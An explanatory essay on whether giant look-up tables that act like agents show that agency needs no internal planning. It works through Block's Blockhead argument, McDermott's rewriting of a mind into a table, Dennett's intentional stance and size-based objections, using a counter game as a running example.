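# Do giant look-up tables that act like agents show that agency needs no internal planning?

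## What is a giant look-up table, and which claim is it meant to refute?

A look-up table is a stored list that pairs each possible input with an output. A giant look-up table (sometimes abbreviated GLUT) is an imaginary one, large enough to hold a suitable response to every situation a machine could meet. Philosophers of mind know the idea best from Ned Block, who described a machine that keeps up a conversation by looking up each reply in a list. A machine could also act this way, playing a game or steering a car by looking up each action in a list that somebody filled in beforehand.

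A machine that plans could take the same actions as the look-up table in the same situations. The planning machine works out what would follow from each available action and picks the one with the best result. The table finds the current situation in its list and takes the action listed next to it. An observer who saw only the actions could not tell the two apart. This seems to show that a system can pursue an outcome through changing circumstances, as agents do, without anything inside it that counts as planning. Whether it does show this depends on how acting like an agent is supposed to be connected to planning, and people have understood that connection in several different ways.

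### Behaviour and structure

A policy is anything that returns an action for each history, regardless of how it works. A history is the sequence of observations the policy has received so far. Look-up tables and planners are both policies. A look-up table is a list with a row for each possible history and an action in every row. A planner computes an action when one is needed, by predicting the outcomes of candidate actions and comparing them.

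Russell and Norvig similarly distinguish the agent function from the agent program in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. The agent function is the mathematical mapping from every possible history to an action. The agent program is what runs on a machine and produces those actions. In principle, one could tabulate the agent function of any system by presenting it with every possible history and recording what it does. (If the system acts partly at random, one would have to present each history many times and record how often each action occurs.) A table can therefore describe any policy from the outside, but the thought experiment is about the very few policies that contain one.

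Different programs can compute the same function. *Behavior versus structure*, a wiki page from Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, gives x + x and 2x as a minimal example. Sorting is a better example, since quicksort and bubble sort turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered list by quite different steps. Some properties, such as description length (the number of bits needed to write a policy down as a program), belong to programs and only indirectly to functions. Infinitely many programs compute any given function, and there is no limit to how long they can be, so a function's description length can only mean the length of its shortest program.

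From here on, agent-like behaviour means steering the world toward a narrow set of outcomes across many environments. The variety of environments matters. A robot that follows the left-hand wall will get out of any maze without loops, but nobody would credit it with foresight. When something succeeds in widely varied surroundings, an observer is tempted to think that it must want something and must be working out how to get it.

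Agent-like structure is the machinery that the observer then supposes to be inside. A common working picture, which its proponents hold fairly loosely, has three parts:

- a world model, which is an inner representation from which the system can predict the results of actions;
- a planning module, which proposes candidate actions and uses the world model to predict the outcome of each;
- a representation of the agent's values, which settles which of the predicted outcomes is preferable, so that the system can take the corresponding action.

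Russell and Norvig define a world model as any knowledge of how the world changes by itself and how the agent's actions change it. This knowledge can be embodied in something as simple as a logic circuit or as elaborate as a scientific theory.

The planning module does a kind of search in which it generates candidates and keeps those that pass a test. A program that scans a list for the right row is also searching in the everyday sense, but it does not count here because it only compares labels and never compares one action with another. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, uses the word more widely, for a subsystem that takes in any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan that does well by that goal. Trying out actions one by one is the brute-force way of doing this. He counts search as structure because the rest of the system interacts with the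 subsystem only through the goal it receives and the plan it returns.

### The table-driven agent

Russell and Norvig write the look-up table as a program a few lines long. The program starts with a complete table and an empty list of percepts, their word for single observations. Each time a percept arrives, the program adds it to the end of the list. It then uses the whole list as the key to find a row of the table, and returns the action in that row. The program stores every percept it has received but never computes what will happen next.

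Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each clean or dirty. The cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so it has four possible percepts. If it should suck when its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square, then the row for the history [A, Clean] contains "Right", the row for [A, Dirty] contains "Suck", and the row for [A, Clean], [A, Dirty] also contains "Suck". The table continues in this way through all the longer histories.

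How many rows is that? Let P be the set of possible percepts, |P| the number of them, and T the agent's lifetime, counted as the number of percepts it will receive in all. There are |P| histories of length one, |P|² of length two, and |P|^T of the full length. The table needs a row for each, which makes

|P| + |P|² + |P|³ + … + |P|^T

rows, or the sum of |P|^t for t = 1 to T. For a vacuum cleaner that lives for three percepts this comes to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84. With ten percepts the figure is 1,398,100.

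If clean squares stay clean and sucking always works, a cleaner that follows its table from the start can encounter only 18 of the 84 histories, so most of the rows are never used. For example, it will never receive [A, Clean] twice in a row, because it moves to B after the first. The table still has a row for that history because it covers every sequence of percepts. A three-line program does the same job as the table for any lifetime. It uses only the current percept, which reduces the cases from 4^T to four.

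For tasks much harder than vacuuming two squares, the table is too large to build. Russell and Norvig put the table for chess at 10^150 entries or more, against fewer than 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. They conclude that the table-driven approach is doomed, because no physical agent could store such a table, no designer would have time to write it, and no agent could learn all its entries from experience. Even if the table were small, they add, the designer would still have no guidance about what to put in the rows. But they grant that the table-driven agent does what its designer wants, because it implements the desired agent function. The thought experiment depends on that concession. Although the giant table can't be built, it is a well-defined example of how a well-behaved policy might look inside.

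### Three ways to play the counter game

A game small enough to work through by hand shows the same contrast without the astronomical numbers. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ferguson opens his lecture notes, *Game Theory*, with this game and solves it backwards from the end. A player who faces one, two or three counters takes them all and wins. A player who faces four has to leave one, two or three, so the opponent can win. From five, six or seven, a player can leave four and win, but from eight, every move leaves the opponent in one of those winning positions. The pattern repeats up the pile, so the best strategy is always to leave a multiple of four. The first player, facing 21, should therefore take one counter.

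Consider three policies that play this game.

The look-up table has 21 rows, one for each number of counters a player might face. The action for 6 counters is 2, for 7 it is 3, and for 21 it is 1. From one counter upwards, the actions repeat the pattern 1, 2, 3, 1. This table is already abridged, since a player who opens the game and always makes the winning move can meet 364 different histories, and a full table would have a row for each. Twenty-one rows are enough because the only thing about the past that matters in this game is how many counters are left.

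The planner stores no answers. Its world model is the rules of the game, under which taking k counters from n leaves n − k and passes the turn to the other player. Its values are simply that it prefers to take the last counter. With six counters left, it tries each move. Taking one leaves five, from which the opponent can leave four and win. Taking three leaves three, and the opponent takes them. Taking two leaves four, and whatever the opponent does next, the planner can take the rest. So it takes two. It does the same on larger piles. If it plays out every line to the end without saving any results, it goes through 223,317 complete games before it removes the first counter from a pile of 21.

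The remaining policy is a rule that divides the number of counters, n, by four and takes as many counters as the remainder, written n mod 4. When n is a multiple of four, the remainder is zero, which is not a legal move. Every legal move from those positions loses against a good opponent, so the choice doesn't matter, and all three policies take one counter there so that they agree everywhere.

The planner, the table and the rule now make the same move from every pile, so an opponent could tell them apart by their play only if the planner's long calculations made it noticeably slower. The rule contains no list of answers, but it does not look ahead either. Showing that a good player is not a look-up table therefore does not show that it is a planner.

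Two changes to the game show how differently the policies are built. If the pile grows to a million counters, the table's description grows to a million rows. The rule's description stays the same length and the planner's nearly so, though the planner would take absurdly long to run. The second change is to make the player who takes the last counter lose, a variant that Ferguson sets as an exercise. The good positions to leave are then 1, 5, 9 and so on, which makes 15 of the original table's 21 rows wrong. The rule is also wrong until somebody works out a new one. The planner needs only one line reversed, the line that records which outcome is better. Russell and Norvig make the same observation about a taxi. A goal-based program will drive to a new destination as soon as someone specifies it, whereas a program made of fixed rules for turning needs new rules.

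The question matters in practice in large part because, as *Behavior versus structure* argues, good behaviour on some set of inputs does not show how a system will behave on others, whereas its structure does. A counter game is a poor example of agent-like behaviour, since it has one small environment and only the opponent varies. A policy that succeeded in a thousand unrelated settings would be a better example, but it too could in principle be a table, a planner, some clever rule, or a mixture.

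### Three readings of the claim

The agent structure problem is the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, reports that look-up tables often come up in discussions of it as a convenient example of a system that has the behaviour without the structure. It is less clear which claim they are meant to refute, because the wording of the conjecture varies. In *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, a post from a fellowship that Dovetail runs, a system with agent-like behaviour "must" have agent-like structure, while Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* says "probably". Wentworth discusses a version in which a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very likely has an internal world model and a search process. The probability approaches one as the system becomes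 larger or its optimisation more powerful. He adds that a result about behaviour alone would not count as a solution.

"Must" allows no exceptions and "very likely" allows some. There is also the matter of where one is supposed to look for the planning. It helps to separate three claims:

- The logical reading: anything that behaves like an agent must, as a matter of logic, plan inside.
- The practical reading: anything that behaves like an agent within realistic limits of size plans inside.
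- The historical reading: where something behaves like an agent, planning or search has occurred either inside it or somewhere in its causal history, meaning the processes that produced it.

On the logical reading, the claim covers every possible system, including those too big to fit in the universe, so it doesn't matter that nobody could build the table for chess. The dispute is then about whether a complete table is possible at all, whether its behaviour is really agent-like, and whether looking up a row involves as little planning as it seems to.

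The practical reading depends on size. Harwood points out that no finite set of tests on a sealed box can exclude a look-up table, because someone could have stored exactly the answers those tests require, but knowing the length of the program inside can. A table gets longer with every input-output pair it holds, while a program that computes the answers has a fixed length. But a length limit that excludes the table for chess still allows the one for the counter game, so much depends on how varied behaviour must be to count as agent-like. Wentworth also sets different standards for proving and disproving the conjecture. A proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, whereas a disproof must show that the conjecture fails in all such frameworks.

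The historical reading, which goes back to a conjecture Scott Garrabrant posted in 2019, concerns where the table's contents came from. In the counter game, somebody had to write a 2 next to the 6. They may have played the position out in their head, copied the entry from a stronger player, or rolled a die and been lucky. The row is the same in every case, so we cannot tell whether this reading is true of the table by inspecting the table alone.

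## Does a table that answers sensibly show that inner processing matters?

The logical reading fails if even one possible system behaves like an agent without planning. Ned Block made an argument of this form about intelligence in 1981. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues against behaviourists, who explain having a mind in terms of what a creature does or could do. It defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do and would do in other circumstances, while one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all.

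McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces the idea to a casual mention by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956. He also cites a claim made that year by McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that a definition of machine thinking must include something about how the machine reaches its responses. Block later gave the argument its first thorough treatment.

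### The definition that Block attacks

Block begins with the Turing Test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each in a separate room, for a fixed time such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is the machine. A behaviourist might define intelligence as passing this test, and Block repairs the obvious faults in that definition before arguing against it.

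A machine might pass the test by luck or fail because of an irrelevant mishap, so a better definition would refer to a disposition to pass. Human judges are also a problem, because they may hold a machine's odd style against it even though it thinks perfectly well, and they are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and replying with stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge and lets the behaviourist assume that somebody has defined a "sensible" reply without circularity. He doubts that anybody could do this, but his argument does not depend on that doubt.

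Block's last repair deals with intelligent beings that do not act intelligently, for example because they are paralyzed or have a reason to play dumb. They still have the capacity to respond sensibly, so Block replaces "disposition" with "capacity". The result, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception, defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, which a dull person has as much as a clever one.

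With these repairs, behaviourism about intelligence is easier to defend than behaviourism about pain. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain but never show it, and we can as easily imagine people who show every sign of pain but feel nothing. An unintelligent system that pretends perfectly to be intelligent is much harder to imagine, because pretending that well seems to require intelligence. So the usual objections show at most that intelligent behaviour is not necessary for intelligence, while Block wants to show that it is not sufficient.

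### A machine that searches through conversations

The number of strings of sentences that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because there are only finitely many words to type. Some of these strings read as a conversation in which one party, whose turns the machine will take, always replies sensibly. Block supposes that a very large and clever team, with plenty of time and a generous grant, could list all of these conversations. The team would probably have to imagine a particular person giving the replies, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

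The machine has this list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and continues this way until the hour is over.

In another version, the programmers write a tree. They choose one sensible response to each possible opening remark, then one to each remark the judge could make next, and so on. The judge's remarks along a branch make up a history, and the response at the end of the branch is the action, so the tree is a look-up table that stores the shared beginnings of histories only once.

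If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent by the neo-Turing Test conception. Block, however, thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of. But the radio has to carry the question to that person first. The machine can reply without contacting the programmers, because they finished their work before the judge typed anything. So Block can say that the machine itself has the capacity to reply, even though the intelligence is the programmers'.

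Block concludes that a capacity for sensible responses is not sufficient for intelligence, and that it matters how a system produces its behaviour. His argument excludes one kind of processing as insufficient but doesn't require any particular kind. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles from ours, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they think. He also doubts that unintelligent systems that respond sensibly have much in common. A computer that worked out the paths of all the particles in your body could also reproduce your conversation, by a method nothing like looking it up, and he suspects that it would not be thinking either.

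### From typed remarks to all behaviour

A machine that only types is far from being an agent. Block extends the case to a robot that would act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation. This requires the robot to have a finite number of possible inputs. One might object that no list could cover all the inputs, since light and pressure seem to vary continuously.

He gives an empirical answer and a conceptual one, and relies more on the second. The empirical answer is that sense organs have limited resolution, so rounding off every stimulus finely enough would make no difference to the brain or to behaviour. For the conceptual answer, suppose the Martians' eyes work like film cameras and send their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If the Martians were otherwise strikingly like us, nobody ought to call them unintelligent because of their eyes. Yet an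 eye with N dots can send only 2^N pictures, and a series of k pictures can take only 2^(Nk) forms. With nine dots there are 512 pictures and 134,217,728 possible series of three. An intelligent being could therefore have finitely many possible histories in a finite time, and programmers could in principle list an action for each of them, as they listed replies to the judge.

McDermott is uneasy about this step. If the list covers only what could physically happen to Aunt Bertha, somebody has to know everything that could, even a jet passing overhead that she might remark on. If it covers every mathematically possible series of stimuli, almost all of them are noise, and McDermott says he can no longer conceive of such a tree. This second difficulty is less serious for a table that only has to act well in the actual world. Most rows in the vacuum cleaner's table are for histories that never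 occur, so filling them at random would not matter.

### Objections and replies

Block considers the objection that the charge against his machine applies to every machine, since somebody programs all of them. He replies that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as our intelligence is our own even though our parents had a great deal to do with it. But somebody thought of each of the string-searcher's replies. If it makes a clever pun, the programmers can say which of them came up with it. Likewise, in the counter game, whoever wrote the planner may never have considered a pile of 17, but somebody or something had to supply the table's entry for 17 before play began.

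Block holds that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. The talk of programmers could suggest that its second-hand replies are the reason, but he says in a note that a machine that came about by accident would be no more intelligent.

Another objector complains that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligence" by adding a condition about what goes on inside, when we ordinarily judge intelligence by what people do. Block answers with an apparently true story. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply back onto the first, and so on. The spectators think he is a genius. When they find out how he does it, they withdraw the compliment without feeling that anyone has redefined "genius". The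 story supports Block's point that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows good performance to mislead, but Jones resembles the radio more than the table, because he needs the grandmasters to keep thinking during the game.

The objector may ask why intelligence should require processing like ours. Block says it need not. He objects that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. This richness may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, and he wishes he could say more about it. But he thinks his argument doesn't need a fuller account, just as one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a better definition.

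Block compares asking whether human beings might turn out to be machines of this kind to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can admit that God would then exist and remain an atheist. Likewise, Block can admit that if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, and that turns out to be string-searching, then string-searchers are intelligent. But he takes it as an empirical fact that human heads don't work this way. A reader who thinks up a new objection to his paper is hardly reciting an answer that somebody recorded years ago, and experiments in cognitive psychology, though crude, count overwhelmingly against the idea.

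The fixed length of the test raises a harder problem. The programmers need to know how long the conversation will last, because the machine has no stored replies beyond that point. Block points out that people also have a limit, since nobody could pass a Turing Test that lasted five hundred years. The objector can reply that people stop because they tire or die, and that with unlimited memory and no such interruptions their understanding of language would let them continue indefinitely, whereas the machine would still run out of tape. Block concedes this. But to state the difference, the objector has to separate the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and a behaviourist is not supposed to mention mechanisms at all. This is a good reply to a behaviourist. There is still a real difference between a finite table and a program that could run for ever, but no actual agent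 lives for ever, so a table that covers an agent's whole lifetime will match everything the agent ever has the chance to do.

Block says his argument requires only that such a machine be logically possible. This is his main answer to the objection that it would not fit into the universe.

### McDermott turns a mind into a table

Almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it, in the experience of McDermott, a computer scientist. He himself does not, and he lays down three rules about what one may imagine:

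- The table must be exhaustive. A program that stores the judge's name and inserts it into later replies is no longer looking everything up, and nobody may assume that a few such tricks would turn a simple chatbot into something that passes the test.
- Nobody may have filled in the table by acting out all the possible conversations.
- It must remain possible that a computational model could account for everything about a human mind except perhaps conscious experience.

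The ban on actors rules out the way Block supposed the table would be made. McDermott defends it with a series of cases. If an actor sat in another room and typed Aunt Bertha's replies, everyone would call it cheating. Suppose instead that a different actor records a reply in advance to each remark the judge could make next, and the system plays back the reply that fits what the judge says. The judge is still conversing with actors, with a short delay. The actors could record two exchanges ahead, then three, and eventually the whole hour. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops communicating with the actors, so the finished tree is as illegitimate a contestant as the single actor.

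He defends the rule about computational models by arguing that without it there would be nothing left to discuss. If no program could ever capture a human mind, the project that Turing's test was meant to judge would be hopeless, and we wouldn't need the table to show that.

Suppose, then, that some program is an accurate model of Aunt Bertha. It has a knowledge base, a store of what she believes, which includes the fact that her husband's name is Herb. It reads a remark, reacts to it by using the knowledge base, types a reply, updates the knowledge base and returns to the beginning. After an hour a clock stops it. McDermott rewrites this program in steps, each of which leaves its behaviour unchanged. They resemble what a compiler does when it translates a program into a faster form, although no sane compiler would take them so far:

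1. Add a counter for the time remaining, so that the program can repeat its cycle only a limited number of times.
2. After the instruction that reads the judge's remark, add a separate branch for every remark the judge could type.
3. Within each branch, the remark and the contents of the knowledge base are now fixed. Work out the reaction in advance, and replace all the code for reacting with an instruction to print the reply. If the code calls for a random number, draw it now.
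4. Unfold the next cycle inside every branch and treat it in the same way, until every branch has run out of time.
5. Rearrange the nested tests into one long list. Each test compares the judge's remarks so far with a stored series and, if they match, prints the reply that goes with it.

The last step produces Block's table. McDermott also stores the timing of each keystroke with the reply, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge might notice if she didn't. So a table can also imitate the pauses of a system that has to work out its answers.

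McDermott then asks at what point in this series the program stopped being intelligent. It can still do everything it could do before, and he finds no plausible point at which it lost its mental states. He infers that if the model had them, the table has them too. He thinks people resist this conclusion because they picture a clerk who looks things up without understanding them. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, for example, compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up in a printed table. McDermott calls this misplaced anthropomorphism, in which one imagines a person doing the job of one part of the computer and then attributes that person's ignorance to the whole computer.

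McDermott has a separate argument about the tree. Any computer that runs for a limited time passes through a finite number of states, so one can draw a tree of everything it might do. The tree doesn't show how the computer gets from one state to the next, which might be by manipulating stored beliefs about Herb. This argument is correct, but it applies to tables that describe a machine, and Block's machine has the list inside it. He accepts that the argument does not cover a program that actually looks up strings, and he offers the rewriting to deal with that case.

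### What survives the rewriting

The same steps work on the counter-game planner, where it is easy to see what happens to the planning. We give the planner a separate branch for each of the 21 piles. In the branch for six counters, we run the look-ahead in advance. It goes through 24 complete games and finds that only taking two wins, so we replace the look-ahead with the instruction "take two". Doing this for all 21 branches means going through 489,395 complete games. The result is the 21-row table, which examines no further games.

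The rewritten program no longer compares any outcomes when it has to move. It behaves as before because somebody ran the comparisons early and kept the results. Programmers call this technique partial evaluation, and its purpose is to perform a program's operations ahead of time when their inputs are known. Each branch stopped planning when a fixed move replaced its look-ahead. A program rewritten only halfway would look up its move from small piles and plan from large ones. McDermott's question about where the change occurs therefore has a precise answer for planning, whatever the answer is for intelligence. Gradual changes can also add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald by losing one hair at a time.

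Each step of the rewriting guarantees that the program will give the same replies to the same remarks during its allotted hour. That guarantee extends to mental states only if having one is entirely a matter of which replies follow which remarks, and Block denies that it is. McDermott anticipates the objection that the rewriting replaces real thought with mere dispositions to type certain things. He answers that the classic argument against behaviourism fails in this case. Philosophers had found that they could not translate a belief into a list of dispositions, because the list could not be completed without mentioning other mental states. But only finitely many things can happen in an hour of typing, so there is a complete list, however long, of what Aunt Bertha would type if she believed that her husband was called Herb.

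A list of everything that follows from a belief need not amount to the belief. In the original program, one stored fact lies behind every reply that mentions Herb, and changing it would change them all. The table has no knowledge base, and Herb's name appears in a huge number of unconnected rows. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson object that the machine's earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones, and McDermott replies that the difference is one of detail. The counter game suggests that the detail matters. The planner could adapt to the reversed game by changing the one line that records which outcome is better. The table cannot adapt this way because the rewriting removed that line. Block says in a note that a system that manipulates symbols may be unintelligent if the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among ours, and rewriting the program as a table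 discards those relations even though it preserves the behaviour.

McDermott's ban on actors also causes trouble for his own table. He says that the rewriting is mindless and so breaks no rule. But working out how the model would react to a particular remark, with a particular knowledge base, is hard to distinguish from running the model on that remark, and the rewriting does this for every possible conversation. If the model has thoughts when it runs, as McDermott wants to allow, then something with thoughts has acted out all the conversations, and the table plays back its replies later. The rewriting steps don't show how to find the replies without running the model, though a sufficiently clever compiler might be able to.

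McDermott does succeed against one part of Block's case. If a compiler produced the table, no programmer need have thought of the pun, so one can't credit all of the wit to Jones. Block can still claim that the processing is too simple, but he admits that he cannot define the richness it lacks. Readers will side with Block if they find the toaster comparison obviously fair, and with McDermott if they find it obvious that optimising a program cannot destroy a mind, but the question about planning does not depend on either intuition.

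### Could behaviour alone disqualify the table?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If he is right, the example supports a version of behaviourism. Ben-Yami follows Wittgenstein, who maintained that as far as psychology is concerned there may be chaos inside.

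If he is right, the machine's actual or potential behaviour must differ somehow from an intelligent speaker's. Block's typing machine shows several possible differences. It cannot discuss this week's news if the programmers finished their work last year, though Block replies that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe couldn't either. It cannot reply after an hour. If someone resets the tree version and types the same remarks, it gives the same answers word for word, although McDermott points out that any program would do this if someone could return it to its original state.

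Defects like these count against a particular table, and a bigger table can usually avoid them. In the counter game, someone might object that the 21-row table isn't a real player because it goes wrong when taking the last counter loses. If the players announce which rule is in force, a 42-row table can handle both rules, and a third rule would take another 21 rows. Block's robot has a row for every series of stimuli it could receive in its lifetime, so there are few defects left to support the behavioural reply. The reply is much stronger against small tables, because a system that does well in only one narrow setting falls short of agent-like behaviour, and we can tell that without looking inside.

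### From intelligence to agency

For the agent structure problem, the question is whether Block's robot is an agent that does not plan. It fairly clearly does not plan, since it only matches its history against a list and never compares one action with another. Whether it is an agent depends on the definition, and a theorist who defines agency by behaviour alone has no obvious reason to deny that it is one.

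The best-known account of this kind comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up. The second is to work from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour it is set for. The third, which he calls the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

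The method has to help us predict things we didn't already know. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but this predicts only that it will stay where it is, which we knew already. The method is more useful for the counter-game table. If we assume that the table wants to take the last counter and knows the rules, we can predict its exact move from every pile except the five losing ones. We could also make these predictions by reading the rows, but for Dennett that would not matter. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from the motions of particles, and says they would still miss something real if they failed to see the pattern that we describe in terms of beliefs and desires.

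Few people would call a 21-row table a believer on this evidence, since Dennett reserves the full title for far more versatile systems. Block's robot would be that versatile. It would be built to do what a person would do, so the intentional stance would work exactly as well on it as on a person.

Dennett nevertheless thinks that what is inside matters. His criterion places "a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". He illustrates this with a thermostat, whose few states are so loosely tied to heat that the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines a thermostat that can also see people shivering, listen to complaints, infer from being in Winnipeg in December that it is probably somewhere cold, and buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Dennett argues that the device must become more complicated inside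 as its links with the world multiply, until it would not work properly in any other setting. Block's robot poses a difficulty for this argument because it would have all of these links but only a longer list instead of the internal complications.

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) responds to critics who had pressed him on this machine, which philosophers had nicknamed the Blockhead. He does not say that it has beliefs, and he agrees that a brain full of sawdust could not sustain them and that there has to be structure inside. He considers whether this is a conceptual truth or a law of nature, and answers that he is speaking of "serious necessities". If he ever met a plausible candidate that violated them, he says, his whole theory of mind would fail. He sets the Blockhead aside because it is at best logically possible, and he thinks we learn nothing of interest from such possibilities. He says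 physicists would not spend long on what to call a thing that attracted iron without having the inner alignment of a magnet, because their whole account depends on the two going together. Two of the critics, Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne, had also found a contradiction between his positions on behaviourism, and he guesses that they are right.

Dennett can decline to discuss the machine because he is not defending a claim about every logically possible system. The logical reading is such a claim, and Block's robot is a direct counterexample to it for anyone who counts whatever behaves like an agent as an agent. Making planning part of the definition of an agent would avoid the counterexample, but it would also make the claim true by definition. Dennett's serious necessities are closer to the practical reading, which a table could refute only if it could exist in a world like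 ours.

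## Does a limit on size rule tables out?

On the practical reading, anything of realistic size that behaves like an agent plans internally. A table refutes that claim only if it is also of realistic size. The usual size estimates are for a table that holds conversations, since sentences are easier to count than sights and sounds.

### The arithmetic of conversation

Block puts one estimate in the mouth of an objector. The psychologist George Miller had reckoned that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. The objector supposes, quite arbitrarily, that 10^15 of these also make sense, and that an hour's test would take a hundred of them. Any of the 10^15 sentences can fill each of the hundred places, so the number of strings is

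(10^15)^100 = 10^1500.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay on whether a giant look-up table could be conscious, Yudkowsky (2008) calculates the table size for a much shorter conversation of twenty remarks with ten words each, in a simplified English of 850 words called Basic English. Each of the 200 words in the conversation can be any of the 850, so the table has 850^200 entries, or about 7.65 × 10^585 (Yudkowsky gives 7.6 × 10^585). Read aloud at an ordinary pace, the conversation would last about a minute.

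Both numbers are higher than they need to be, because they include every possible variation in the machine's own remarks. In the tree version of Block's machine, the programmers write only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's choices multiply the number of conversations. If the judge contributes half the sentences, Block's number falls to 10^750 and Yudkowsky's to 850^100, or about 8.7 × 10^292. Leaving out nonsense would reduce Yudkowsky's number further, but a judge can type nonsense, and a table without a row for it would have no reply. Both reduced numbers still far exceed the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

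### Block's replies

Block mainly answers that his machine need only be logically possible. He takes the behaviourist definition of intelligence to be a claim about a concept, and one conceivable exception can refute such a claim. To someone who might defend the definition as a law of psychology instead, Block replies that the limits on storage come from physics. In a world with different physics, people with exactly our psychology could live alongside the machine, so the definition would fail there even as a law of psychology.

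He also doubts that physics forbids the machine. If matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible, there may be no limit to how much information fits in a space the size of a head. He imagines, for example, creatures as small as electrons that record the information for us.

A more practical suggestion is to lower the standard. People who take a long Turing Test get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that did only as well as most people might manage with a fairly small number of trees and some tricks like those in Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program. Block admits that such tricks only delay the explosion in size, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence". But he thinks ingenious programmers might delay it long enough to imitate human conversation.

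Dennett, who responded to an early version of the paper at a conference in 1978, proposed changing the definition instead, so that sensible responses would count as intelligence only if the system produced them without exponential growth in the resources it uses. A resource grows exponentially if each extra step of a task multiplies it by the same factor, and polynomially if it grows as a fixed power of the number of steps. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^10 histories of length ten and 10^20 of length twenty. A resource that grew as the cube of the length would rise only from 1,000 to 8,000.

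Block replies that this change concedes his case, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the system. He adds that his machine, or some variant of it, may still qualify if the definition requires only that a system postpone the explosion for long enough. If the definition requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our own minds may also work by methods that eventually explode.

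The concession doesn't matter for the agent structure problem, which is about the inside of the system. The dilemma does matter, because anyone who wants to exclude tables by size has to decide which resource to limit and how strictly. In the counter game, one could easily choose the wrong resource. Each extra counter multiplies the number of games the planner works through by about 1.84, whereas using the table only requires finding one row. A ban on exponential running time would therefore exclude the planner and keep the table, so a limit meant to exclude tables has to apply to storage.

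### How long could a table keep talking?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is logically possible and that a definition of intelligence needs some condition on a system's internal workings. He proposes the condition that the system can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. He argues that a Turing Test can show, with very little chance of error, that a machine meets this condition.

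His model is the interactive proof, a technique from computer science in which a verifier asks random questions that a pretender could answer only by luck. Suppose someone claims that two large networks have different patterns of connections, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network, scrambles its labels and asks the claimant which one it was. If the networks differ, the claimant can work out the answer every time. If they don't, the claimant can only guess, and the chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2^k.

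A judge can test a talking machine in much the same way, by choosing sequences of remarks at random. Shieber compares this to throwing darts blindly at a board to estimate how much of it is red. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible sequences, the probability that it would respond sensibly to more than three quarters of k random ones would be below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for a hundred sequences and about 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. A judge who gets such a good result can therefore be practically certain that the machine could handle at least half of all possible sequences, counting those the judge never tried.

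A small table might pass a finite set of tests because its rows happen to match them. A table that holds only the answers to the test questions grows in proportion to the number of questions, but whoever fills it in must know the questions in advance. If the judge picks them at random after the table is filled in, it can pass reliably only by covering a large fraction of all possible sequences. The number of possible sequences is exponentially large, so a table covering even half of them would be exponentially large too.

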